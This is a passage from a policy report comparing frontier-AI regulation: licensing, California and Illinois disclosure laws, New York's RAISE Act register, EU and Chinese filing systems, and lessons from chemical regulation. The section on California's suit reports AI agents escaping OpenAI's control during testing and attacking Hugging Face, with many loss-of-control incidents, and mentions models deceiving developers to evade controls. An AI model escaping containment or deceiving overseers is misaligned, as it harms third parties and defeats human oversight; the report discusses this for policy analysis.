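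Political misuse is a more immediate danger. An administration that can refuse a model could block it because the company had criticised the president, or because officials disliked the model's answers on politics, and give safety as the reason. A registrar who can only return incomplete forms has much less power to threaten a company.

The United States already has some of this problem without a licensing law. According to Third Way, vetting is voluntary, but the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export control directives. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that agencies were sued amid complaints that they revealed very little about how they tested frontier models. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR in effect formalises the administration's existing approach.

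A statute could limit that discretion by requiring published standards, written reasons for each refusal and a quick appeal to a court. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" alongside government oversight. A licensing law without such limits would give future presidents a firmer legal basis for favouring some companies over others, but one that included them could leave companies better protected than they are under informal pressure from the White House.

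The SAFE AI Act's emergency power needs particularly careful limits because the commerce secretary would receive it almost immediately, while most of the other measures would wait 18 months. During that period, the government could halt a model before it had finished building its system for evaluating models. Any threshold based on computation would also need revising before its first use, because at the rate McKernon and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall to about a quarter in 18 months. The delay will be longer if Congress doesn't act by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends and the sponsors of unfinished bills have to reintroduce them.

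## The case for disclosure and later intervention

Some people want more than a register but don't want officials to approve models in advance. They would require developers to publish how they manage a model's dangers and to report serious failures. The state would step in once it had evidence of a problem. California adopted the disclosure part of this plan in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53*, usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

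The fullest defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves it to the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check what the companies say. The paper takes its slogan from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

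The people who worked on *Trust but Verify* know the subject well, but some have since joined companies that the law regulates. Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the 2023 call for a register, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the project, is at OpenAI. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives the companies' incident reports.

John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

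### What California and Illinois require

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the main threshold that McKernon and colleagues proposed for their register. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do when they find them, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading human control.

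When such a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Illinois copied most of this in July 2026 and added a mandatory audit. The table draws on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

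| Duty | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one | Same |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | Every year, for large developers |
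| Company filing with the state | None | Every year, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws go well beyond registration because they make a company's promises binding. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But nobody in either state government decides whether a framework is strict enough, and neither law lets officials refuse a model.

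### Promises that companies write themselves

Suppose Larch promises in its framework to hold back any model whose safeguards fail more than once in 50 dangerous requests. Larch 3's safeguards fail once in 20. If Larch releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But Larch could raise its limit to one in 10 and release the model the same day. It would then have 30 days to publish the new limit with a justification.

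Larch would face even less legal risk if it had promised only to "apply appropriate safeguards", because a vague promise is harder to break. The law therefore gives careful companies a reason to write less precise frameworks. Journalists and customers can embarrass a company that does this, and competitors may try to look better, but the state can't require the company to give a number.

The penalties are also small. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue, for one violation. Under the 4% maximum that McKernon and colleagues borrowed from European law, it would pay up to $20 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS found that legislators also added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it.

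That removal weakened the "verify" half of the slogan. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The late amendments weakened verification further by removing whistleblower protection for contractors. ARI quotes Newsom himself saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

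Illinois's audits should help, because the auditor will see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit is a check on compliance, so an auditor would report that Larch had broken its own limit without having to consider whether one failure in 50 was too many.

Officials will also see less than the auditor does. As passed by the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer redact the audit report before sending it to the state, and officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. Protecting trade secrets from the public makes sense, but it is much harder to see why the attorney general, who has to enforce the law, shouldn't read the whole report.

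### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should apply to large developers and not to particular models. They say this structure could support anything from transparency rules to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They take no firm position on how strict the rules should be, but they think some meaningful transparency requirement is justified.

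They argue that training computation has become a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, performed better when given more computation after training to "think" about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Training computation is also difficult to measure, because legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs or the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

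Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop an employee from sabotaging its security systems, or let a foreign government steal a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, one a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and the other a weaker model that knows about them. The two could be dangerous together, and an approval system that examined one model at a time could easily miss this.

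They compare AI developers to banks, because a bank's bad management can quickly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does. Under their approach, a developer would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report big decisions between these disclosures. Officials wouldn't have to decide when an updated model had become a new one, which is a problem for both registers and approval schemes.

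Their sample rule would cover any company that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. SB 53 combines the two approaches, because a developer must have trained a large enough model and its heavier duties depend on revenue. Revenue seems a worse test than spending. A start-up could raise $5 billion, train the most capable model in the world and still not have to publish a framework because it had sold very little the year before, whereas a spending threshold would cover it.

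Neither test deals well with small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, rules for the five or ten largest firms won't be enough, and they say they don't have a very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent attempt at later intervention so far began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. It also says that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

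OpenAI says the July attack didn't affect its customers' data or its services, and that it has since isolated its tests better and added monitoring. Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

Bonta's office is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. SB 53's incident-reporting rule would have been difficult to use. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this covers agents that escaped during a hacking test. The legislature's analysis shows that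 earlier drafts defined incidents more broadly.

So a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times without a clear duty to tell the state. That is a serious flaw in a law intended to produce early evidence, because an escape that hurts nobody is the kind of warning officials need. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The simplest remedy would be to require a report whenever a model escapes a restricted environment, even if it does no damage.

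Getting the facts afterwards has proved hard as well. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, which describes the response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, it supports the argument that companies produce evidence sooner when they can't sell a model without it.

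The state laws also don't ensure that evidence survives. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the laws require companies to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but records of what an agent did are likely to matter more after an attack.

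The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation per entity for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, but it could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and wants a court to order changes to its practices. Such an order could matter far more than the fines, but it would come at least four months after the attack.

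### How voluntary is federal review?

The federal government has moved towards reviewing models before release, though no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then considered a compulsory process. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted future models with major security implications released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have amounted to requiring approval.

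The executive order of 2 June was much milder: it disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and offered developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days. CAISI, the federal testing office, has agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to block non-citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the directive was probably not punishment for refusing to cooperate. But it showed every developer that officials could restrict a model without a licensing law. A company can legally decline the review, but doing so would be a considerable risk. This helps explain why the journalists who compared the bills before Congress thought MONITOR, the licensing bill, would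 formalise what the administration already does.

The government then drew up a framework in August but didn't publish it, and it reached an accord with six companies on 29 September. Supporters of disclosure should find this troubling, because the public can't read the rules and a developer can't easily tell what would lead officials to restrict its model.

### What would let the government stop a model

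Any plan for later intervention has to specify what evidence is enough to act on and who decides. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties, but it gives no one the power to take a model off the market. Two federal proposals would go further.

In Anthropic's leaked draft bill, a court would decide whether a model posed an imminent risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The thresholds resemble those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but "imminent" is a much harder test to meet than SB 53's "foreseeable". A court would protect companies from an administration that wanted to punish them for political reasons, but it would have to hear evidence from both sides while the danger continued.

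The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that test. It lasted less than three days, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. To stop OpenAI's models afterwards, the government would have had to persuade a judge that a much worse attack was about to happen.

The FRONTIER Act, first drafted in July and since revised, would now leave the decision to a regulator with no binding federal safety standards to apply. Officials could act on weaker evidence than a court would need, and probably much faster, but developers would know little beforehand about what they had to avoid. In effect, the regulator would review a model's merits separately in each emergency.

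Ball and Ramakrishnan identify another problem, which is that companies would have a reason not to look for a model's dangerous properties, or not to disclose them, if legal duties depended on those properties. A power to block models could have the same effect, especially since the developer often knows most about the danger. Congress could reduce this problem by basing a temporary suspension on specific events, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Outsiders can often discover such events, so the developer would gain less by staying silent. The suspension could last until the developer had shown what went wrong and fixed it.

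### The risk of waiting

The main objection to this approach is that evidence may come too late. If a model helps someone release a deadly virus, a fine or court order can't undo the harm or recall weights that people have already downloaded. In these cases, a rule that lets officials act only after a serious incident gives them no useful power.

*Trust but Verify* answers that the alternative is to make lasting rules before anyone knows which ones work. It adds that published test results and confidential reports on internal use should reveal some dangers before anyone is hurt. It says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter," and that better evidence would help legislators decide whether to require more. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had earlier also presented the law's transparency measures as a way to generate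 evidence.

Disclosure and later intervention work well for dangers that first appear in milder forms. Agents escaped OpenAI's control many times without killing anyone, and regulators could have learned something from each escape if they had heard about it promptly. But the first clear sign of danger from biological weapons could be a mass killing, so legislators have a stronger reason to require a test for that danger before release, even if the test is imperfect. They could require tests for a few specified dangers and rely on disclosure for the rest.

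The speed of AI development also weakens the case for waiting. *Trust but Verify* itself warns that AI might fully automate AI research, possibly causing an "intelligence explosion". A report every three months could be out of date before an official reads it, and SB 53 lets a developer propose a different reasonable schedule, with no minimum frequency. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but the summary must be anonymous, so the public won't learn from it which companies have repeated incidents.

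## AI registers and filing systems in law

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to register with the state. California has no such requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out, although the two states' laws are otherwise very similar. New York's requirement is the closest that current AI law comes to pure registration. The European Union and China also require developers to file information, but one Chinese procedure called "filing" is much closer to approval.

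### New York's disclosure statement

The duty in section 1428 of New York's General Business Law applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A developer must give its legal and trading names, its main address, its offices in New York and three people whom officials can contact. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A listed company has to name only holders of 50% or more, which many listed companies don't have.

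The statute doesn't require any information about models. Larch, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, wouldn't have to tell the registration office that Larch 3 exists, let alone that its safeguards fail one time in twenty. That figure might appear in the risk summary on Larch's website, which New York and California both require as a separate duty.

Larch would have to renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changed materially. It would also have to renew whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changed, which is odd because the statement does not have to identify a model.

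Under the New York State Senate's text, a statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also write rules for further reporting. It could therefore ask for a list of models without a new law, and that list would make the register much more useful.

Unlike New York's law on securities offerings, section 1428 lets a developer operate before officials have accepted its statement. Larch could file on 31 December and keep operating the next day. The office could object to a missing address, but it couldn't reject the statement on the grounds that Larch 3 was dangerous.

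Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, including those for later fine-tuning. The register that McKernon and colleagues proposed, by contrast, would not have covered a model until its public release.

### What it costs not to file

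After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

For other breaches, such as failing to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster, an amendment signed in March 2026 cut those maximums from the $10 million and $30 million that legislators first passed. A developer's daily fines for staying off the register would take 1,000 days to reach $1 million.

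The maximum penalty for not filing may be higher than $365,000. The daily fine is "in addition to any other penalty", and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document". The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes such documents to include the disclosure statement. If so, a first offender could owe $1,365,000 after a year. The wording supports Wiley, but a developer could argue that legislators had no reason to write a small penalty for something that already carried a large one.

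The daily fine is also loosely drafted. It applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. The fine probably does not reach business customers, because the section requires only large developers to file, but someone could argue that it does and so creates the duty on buyers that Hadfield wanted.

None of this will matter much for well-known companies, which can fill in the form in an afternoon and would be embarrassed to be missing from the published list. The list omits contact details, but the law doesn't specify whether it should name the owners.

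Developers will share the cost of running the office, and may not operate a frontier model in New York until they have paid. If there are only a few developers, each will pay a large share, and the office will depend on the industry it supervises for its income. Because the law makes payment compulsory, developers' ability to use that dependence to influence the office is limited.

The office is new and small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September, less than four months before the filing deadline. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

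New York is also setting up a centre to test frontier AI independently, Spangler reported on the day the portal opened (*AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). But registration under section 1428 doesn't depend on a test result. If the centre found that Larch 3 was dangerous, Larch's registration would still be valid.

### The European Union's list of powerful models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model qualifies if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025.

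Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer that plans a very large training run may therefore have to notify it before the run ends.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. Commission officials judge the argument, and if they reject it, the extra duties apply. They can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. In both cases officials are deciding which rules apply to the model, not whether it is safe enough to sell. The developer doesn't have to wait for their decision before selling it.

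The extra duties include testing the model for dangers, reducing any that turn up, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models, though it can leave out trade secrets. Readers would at least learn which models these duties cover, which New York's list won't tell them.

These rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable last updated in October 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is more than 40 times what New York's daily fines would total in a year. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and officials can learn from a notice which models might later need such an order.

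### The EU database of high-risk systems

The Act's other list covers products built with AI. Many systems used in fields such as hiring, education and access to essential services are classed as high-risk, and their providers must enter them in an EU database before selling them. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

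Convergence Analysis described the database in 2024 as a fairly light layer of tracking, useful mainly as a contact directory. Providers must also meet much heavier requirements, including rules on data quality and human oversight. For most of the uses the database covers, though, they check their own compliance, so an entry usually records a provider's own judgment that its product is lawful.

Some providers must register even if they conclude that the high-risk rules don't apply to them. Suppose a company sells software that converts job applications into a standard format. Hiring is on the high-risk list, but the Act exempts software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people. The company can decide for itself that its software is exempt, but it must still register.

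A competitor might claim the same exemption for software that ranks the applicants. Nobody would check the claim beforehand, but an official could search the database for exempt hiring tools, notice the ranking software and ask to see the company's reasoning. Bare registration works well here because the claim would otherwise sit in the company's own files, where an official would have no reason to look for it. Registration won't catch a provider who never admits that the product has anything to do with hiring.

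The European Commission proposed abolishing this duty in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the final law still requires exempt providers to register but simplifies the information they must provide. Legislators did this to lower compliance costs, according to the European Parliament's official summary. A shorter form is sensible as long as companies must still explain why they are exempt. Without that explanation, an official couldn't tell the formatting tool from the ranking tool.

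### What the omnibus delayed

According to Digital Policy Alert, the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duty to register depends on these rules, so the number of entries before December 2027 does not show how many high-risk systems are in use.

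The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards and partly to member states that were slow to set up authorities. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

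The EU's slow progress on standards is a warning for anyone who wants merit review of frontier models. The EU took more than three years to produce one standard, and the Commission hasn't yet requested any for general-purpose models. In the meantime, the Commission points developers to a code of practice.

The EU could have opened the register on time and delayed only the harder rules, because a company can state its name and its product's purpose without a technical standard. Officials would then have had more than a year of filings to learn from by the end of 2027. Hadfield's case for registering first is strongest in this situation.

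### China's algorithm register

China has required some companies to register their algorithms since March 2022. The rule covers algorithms that have "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. According to Convergence Analysis, officials mainly had in mind algorithms that recommend videos and posts. A company files its name, the algorithm's field of use and a report assessing its own risks.

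The company has ten working days after launch to file, so the service is already running when officials first see the papers. Within 30 working days, officials must issue a number and publish the entry if the file is complete, or refuse and give reasons if it isn't. They check only for completeness at this stage, although they can follow up on the self-assessment later. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000).

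Later rules extended the register to software that generates images, voices and text. Convergence Analysis described these rules in 2024 as additions to the same register. The 2023 measures on generative AI also required a security assessment, for which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, created a separate and much stricter procedure.

### How a Chinese chatbot gets its number

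A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must complete this second filing before launch. It prepares a safety report, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial internet office reads the file and tests the model. If satisfied, the office sends the file to the national regulator, which does its own review.

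A technical document published in February 2024 set out what the company has to show, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document included these tests:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample.
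- It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.
- People read at least 4,000 pieces of the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

Because refusals are limited, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. The model has to discuss the political system in terms that officials will accept. The first group of risks covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government or damaging the country's image.

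The procedure is merit review, and in practice approval, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Officials hold the product to a substantive standard and can keep it off the market, and a company that hears nothing has to wait.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed its first review for reasons that weren't clear. The company consulted its peers, made some guesses and passed on the second attempt, after months. The regulator names the services that pass but not those that fail, so outsiders can't calculate the refusal rate.

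The system handles many services. The regulator had accepted filings for 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Companies that build a product on someone else's filed model need only a simpler local registration, so officials don't have to test the same model repeatedly.

This gives supporters of approval evidence that a state can review AI models on their merits without stopping the industry, but the evidence is about reviewing the content of answers. An official can read a chatbot's reply about the Communist Party and tell at once whether it is acceptable. Reading replies is a much worse way to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or would escape its developer's control.

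Larch 3's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The Chinese pass mark for refusals is also 95%, but the questions in that test are mostly about politics and discrimination, so Larch 3's score might not show how well it blocks requests about chemistry.

### What a filing number certifies

Chinese products built on a filed model have to display the model's name and filing number, which customers could easily mistake for a mark of quality. When the Cyberspace Administration published its first list of blockchain services in 2019, it warned against a similar mistake, saying that filing only recorded information about a service and didn't endorse the company or its products. It also prohibited commercial use of the filing.

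The same warning would suit the algorithm register, where officials check only that the paperwork is complete. It fits chatbots less well because officials have tested them, but passing a test of political content gives a customer no reason to trust a chatbot's medical advice.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a federal filing duty for frontier models, which President Biden created by executive order in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the model threshold in about 11 and a half days.

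Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Convergence Analysis noted that the threshold was above every model at the time. Officials would therefore have heard about new models while companies were still planning them.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning the duty into regular quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months. The duty required far more information about models than New York will, but it rested on an order that the next president could cancel in a day. To end New York's requirement, the legislature would have to repeal section 1428. The federal reports were confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether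 officials learned anything useful from them.

### India's permission rule

For two weeks in March 2024, India went further than any of these governments. On 1 March its technology ministry issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was still under test or unreliable. The advisory didn't define "unreliable", explain how to apply for permission or set a standard for granting it.

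Start-ups and investors protested, and within days a minister said that the rule was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but required platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable. The episode is weak evidence against approval in general, since the ministry had prepared nothing that a reviewer needs. But it does show that announcing a compulsory permission rule can amount to a ban when nobody is ready to grant permission, whereas a badly prepared register would have left companies free to carry on.

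The table compares the seven systems. India's row describes the first advisory.

| System | Who files | Trigger | What officials check | If officials say nothing | Sanction | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York disclosure statement | Large developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Whether the company has filed, paid and given true details | Developer may operate once it has filed and paid | $1,000 a day, possibly with larger penalties | List of developers |
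| EU systemic-risk notice | Developers of general-purpose models | Passing 10²⁵ operations, or learning that the model will | Any argument that the model should be exempt | Developer may sell | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | List of models |
| EU high-risk database | Providers, including those who claim an exemption, and public authorities | Sale or use, under rules that start in December 2027 | Nothing before entry in most cases | Provider may sell once registered | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for high-risk providers | Most entries |
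| Chinese algorithm filing | Providers of influential algorithms | Launch, with ten working days to file | Whether the file is complete | Service continues | Up to 100,000 yuan | Basic details and filing number |
| Chinese generative AI filing | Providers of public chatbots and similar services | Before public launch | Documents, training data and the model's answers | Provider waits | No launch, or suspension of the service | Services that passed |
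| US reporting duty, 2023–25 | Developers and owners of large clusters | Planning or carrying out large-scale training, or acquiring a large cluster | Reports, with no standard to meet | Developer may proceed | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Nothing |
| Indian advisory, March 2024 | Platforms | Before offering an untested or unreliable model | Never specified | Platform waits | Threat of action under existing internet law | Nothing specified |

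## Can regulators build on unexamined filings? Evidence from chemicals

Most AI registers are too new to show whether officials who start by collecting filings go on to use them. Chemical regulators have been collecting filings since the 1970s. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a list of the chemicals already on sale and 90 days' notice of each new one. It also gave EPA the power to demand tests and ban dangerous chemicals, which is more power than regulators would start with under the proposed AI registers.

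EPA rarely used those powers on the chemicals it had listed. It did better with new chemicals because it needed less proof to act on them, even though most notices contained no test results. The European Union later built its own system on filings but required companies to supply test data. Its regulators have had more information, though many of the files have serious gaps.

### 62,000 chemicals on a list

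About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979. EPA put them on an inventory, and companies could keep making them without review. TSCA allowed the agency to examine their risks but generally set no deadline or method for doing so.

A generation later, EPA had reviewed an estimated 2% of the 62,000 chemicals, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA had required tests on fewer than 200, or about 0.3%. It had used its main power to ban or restrict chemicals to regulate only five substances or groups of substances.

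The problems began with the testing rules. Before EPA could order a test, it had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment might be heavily exposed. An official who suspected that an untested solvent damaged the liver therefore needed some evidence of danger before EPA could order a test, unless the solvent qualified on production and exposure.

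EPA also lacked the facts it needed to use the exposure route. Officials had to estimate how many workers and consumers inhaled or touched a chemical, how much of it, and for how long. They told GAO that a single testing rule took two to ten years to finish. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals by 1990 and hadn't finished assessing those.

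In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It wanted six basic facts about each one's toxicity and behaviour in the environment. Only 7% of the chemicals had data on all six, and 43% had none. EPA had kept an inventory of chemicals for almost twenty years by then, but officials still knew very little about what those chemicals did.

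EPA then asked companies to volunteer the data, and they began providing it for about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, far more than the agency had tested by order. But about 300 of the chemicals on EPA's original list had no volunteer, and EPA would still have had to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting any chemical whose results looked bad. Federal testing of AI models also depends on voluntary agreements. The chemicals programme suggests that such agreements can produce a lot of data quickly, as long as somebody has the power to act against companies that don't volunteer.

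### Ninety days' notice

A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days beforehand. If the agency did nothing, production could begin. The notice covered the chemical's identity, how the company would make it, the expected volume and uses, and any test data the company already had.

Companies didn't have to run any tests, and EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the company would have had to hand over a bad result. These companies behaved much as Larch, the imaginary AI developer, would have with its $2 million safety test.

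EPA filled the gap with computer models that predicted a chemical's toxicity from test results for similar chemicals. In a 2001 industry study of polymers, the models were highly accurate on toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong about the growth of algae in roughly a quarter of cases. EPA believed that its methods produced more false alarms than missed dangers, though officials admitted that nobody had validated the methods' overall accuracy for regulatory use.

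Even with such thin files, EPA's reviews had reduced the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after learning that EPA planned to impose controls. For over 1,200 other chemicals, EPA ordered protections for workers, or toxicity tests once production reached a certain level. A count of formal bans would miss nearly all of these actions, just as a count of refusals understates how much state reviewers affected share offerings.

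EPA did much more about new chemicals than old ones, partly because of the burden of proof. If EPA had too little information to evaluate a new chemical and thought it might pose an unreasonable risk, it could restrict production until better data arrived. With an old chemical, production continued while officials built their case. The comparison isn't perfect, because an old chemical has manufacturers and customers to defend it, and a withdrawn notice is a much less significant outcome than a ban. Still, the same agency, working under the same Act, achieved more where it could hold up a company for lack of data.

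### Filings that went out of date

EPA used the estimated volumes and uses in a company's notice to judge how many people a new chemical would reach. Companies generally didn't have to correct these estimates once production began. Suppose a company expected to make ten tonnes of a solvent for use in sealed machines, and EPA decided that few workers would breathe it. If the company later sold a thousand tonnes as a household cleaner, the notice would still list ten tonnes for use in sealed machines.

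EPA could prevent this by writing a rule that certain changes counted as a "significant new use", which required another notice and 90-day wait. It did so for about 570 of the 32,000 chemicals, less than 2%. For the rest, officials had to notice for themselves that a chemical's use had changed.

Outsiders could do little to help, because about 95% of notices contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA had the power to challenge these claims but lacked the staff, and it challenged about 14 a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. EPA presumably picked the weakest ones, but the result still suggests that companies kept a good deal secret without a strong reason.

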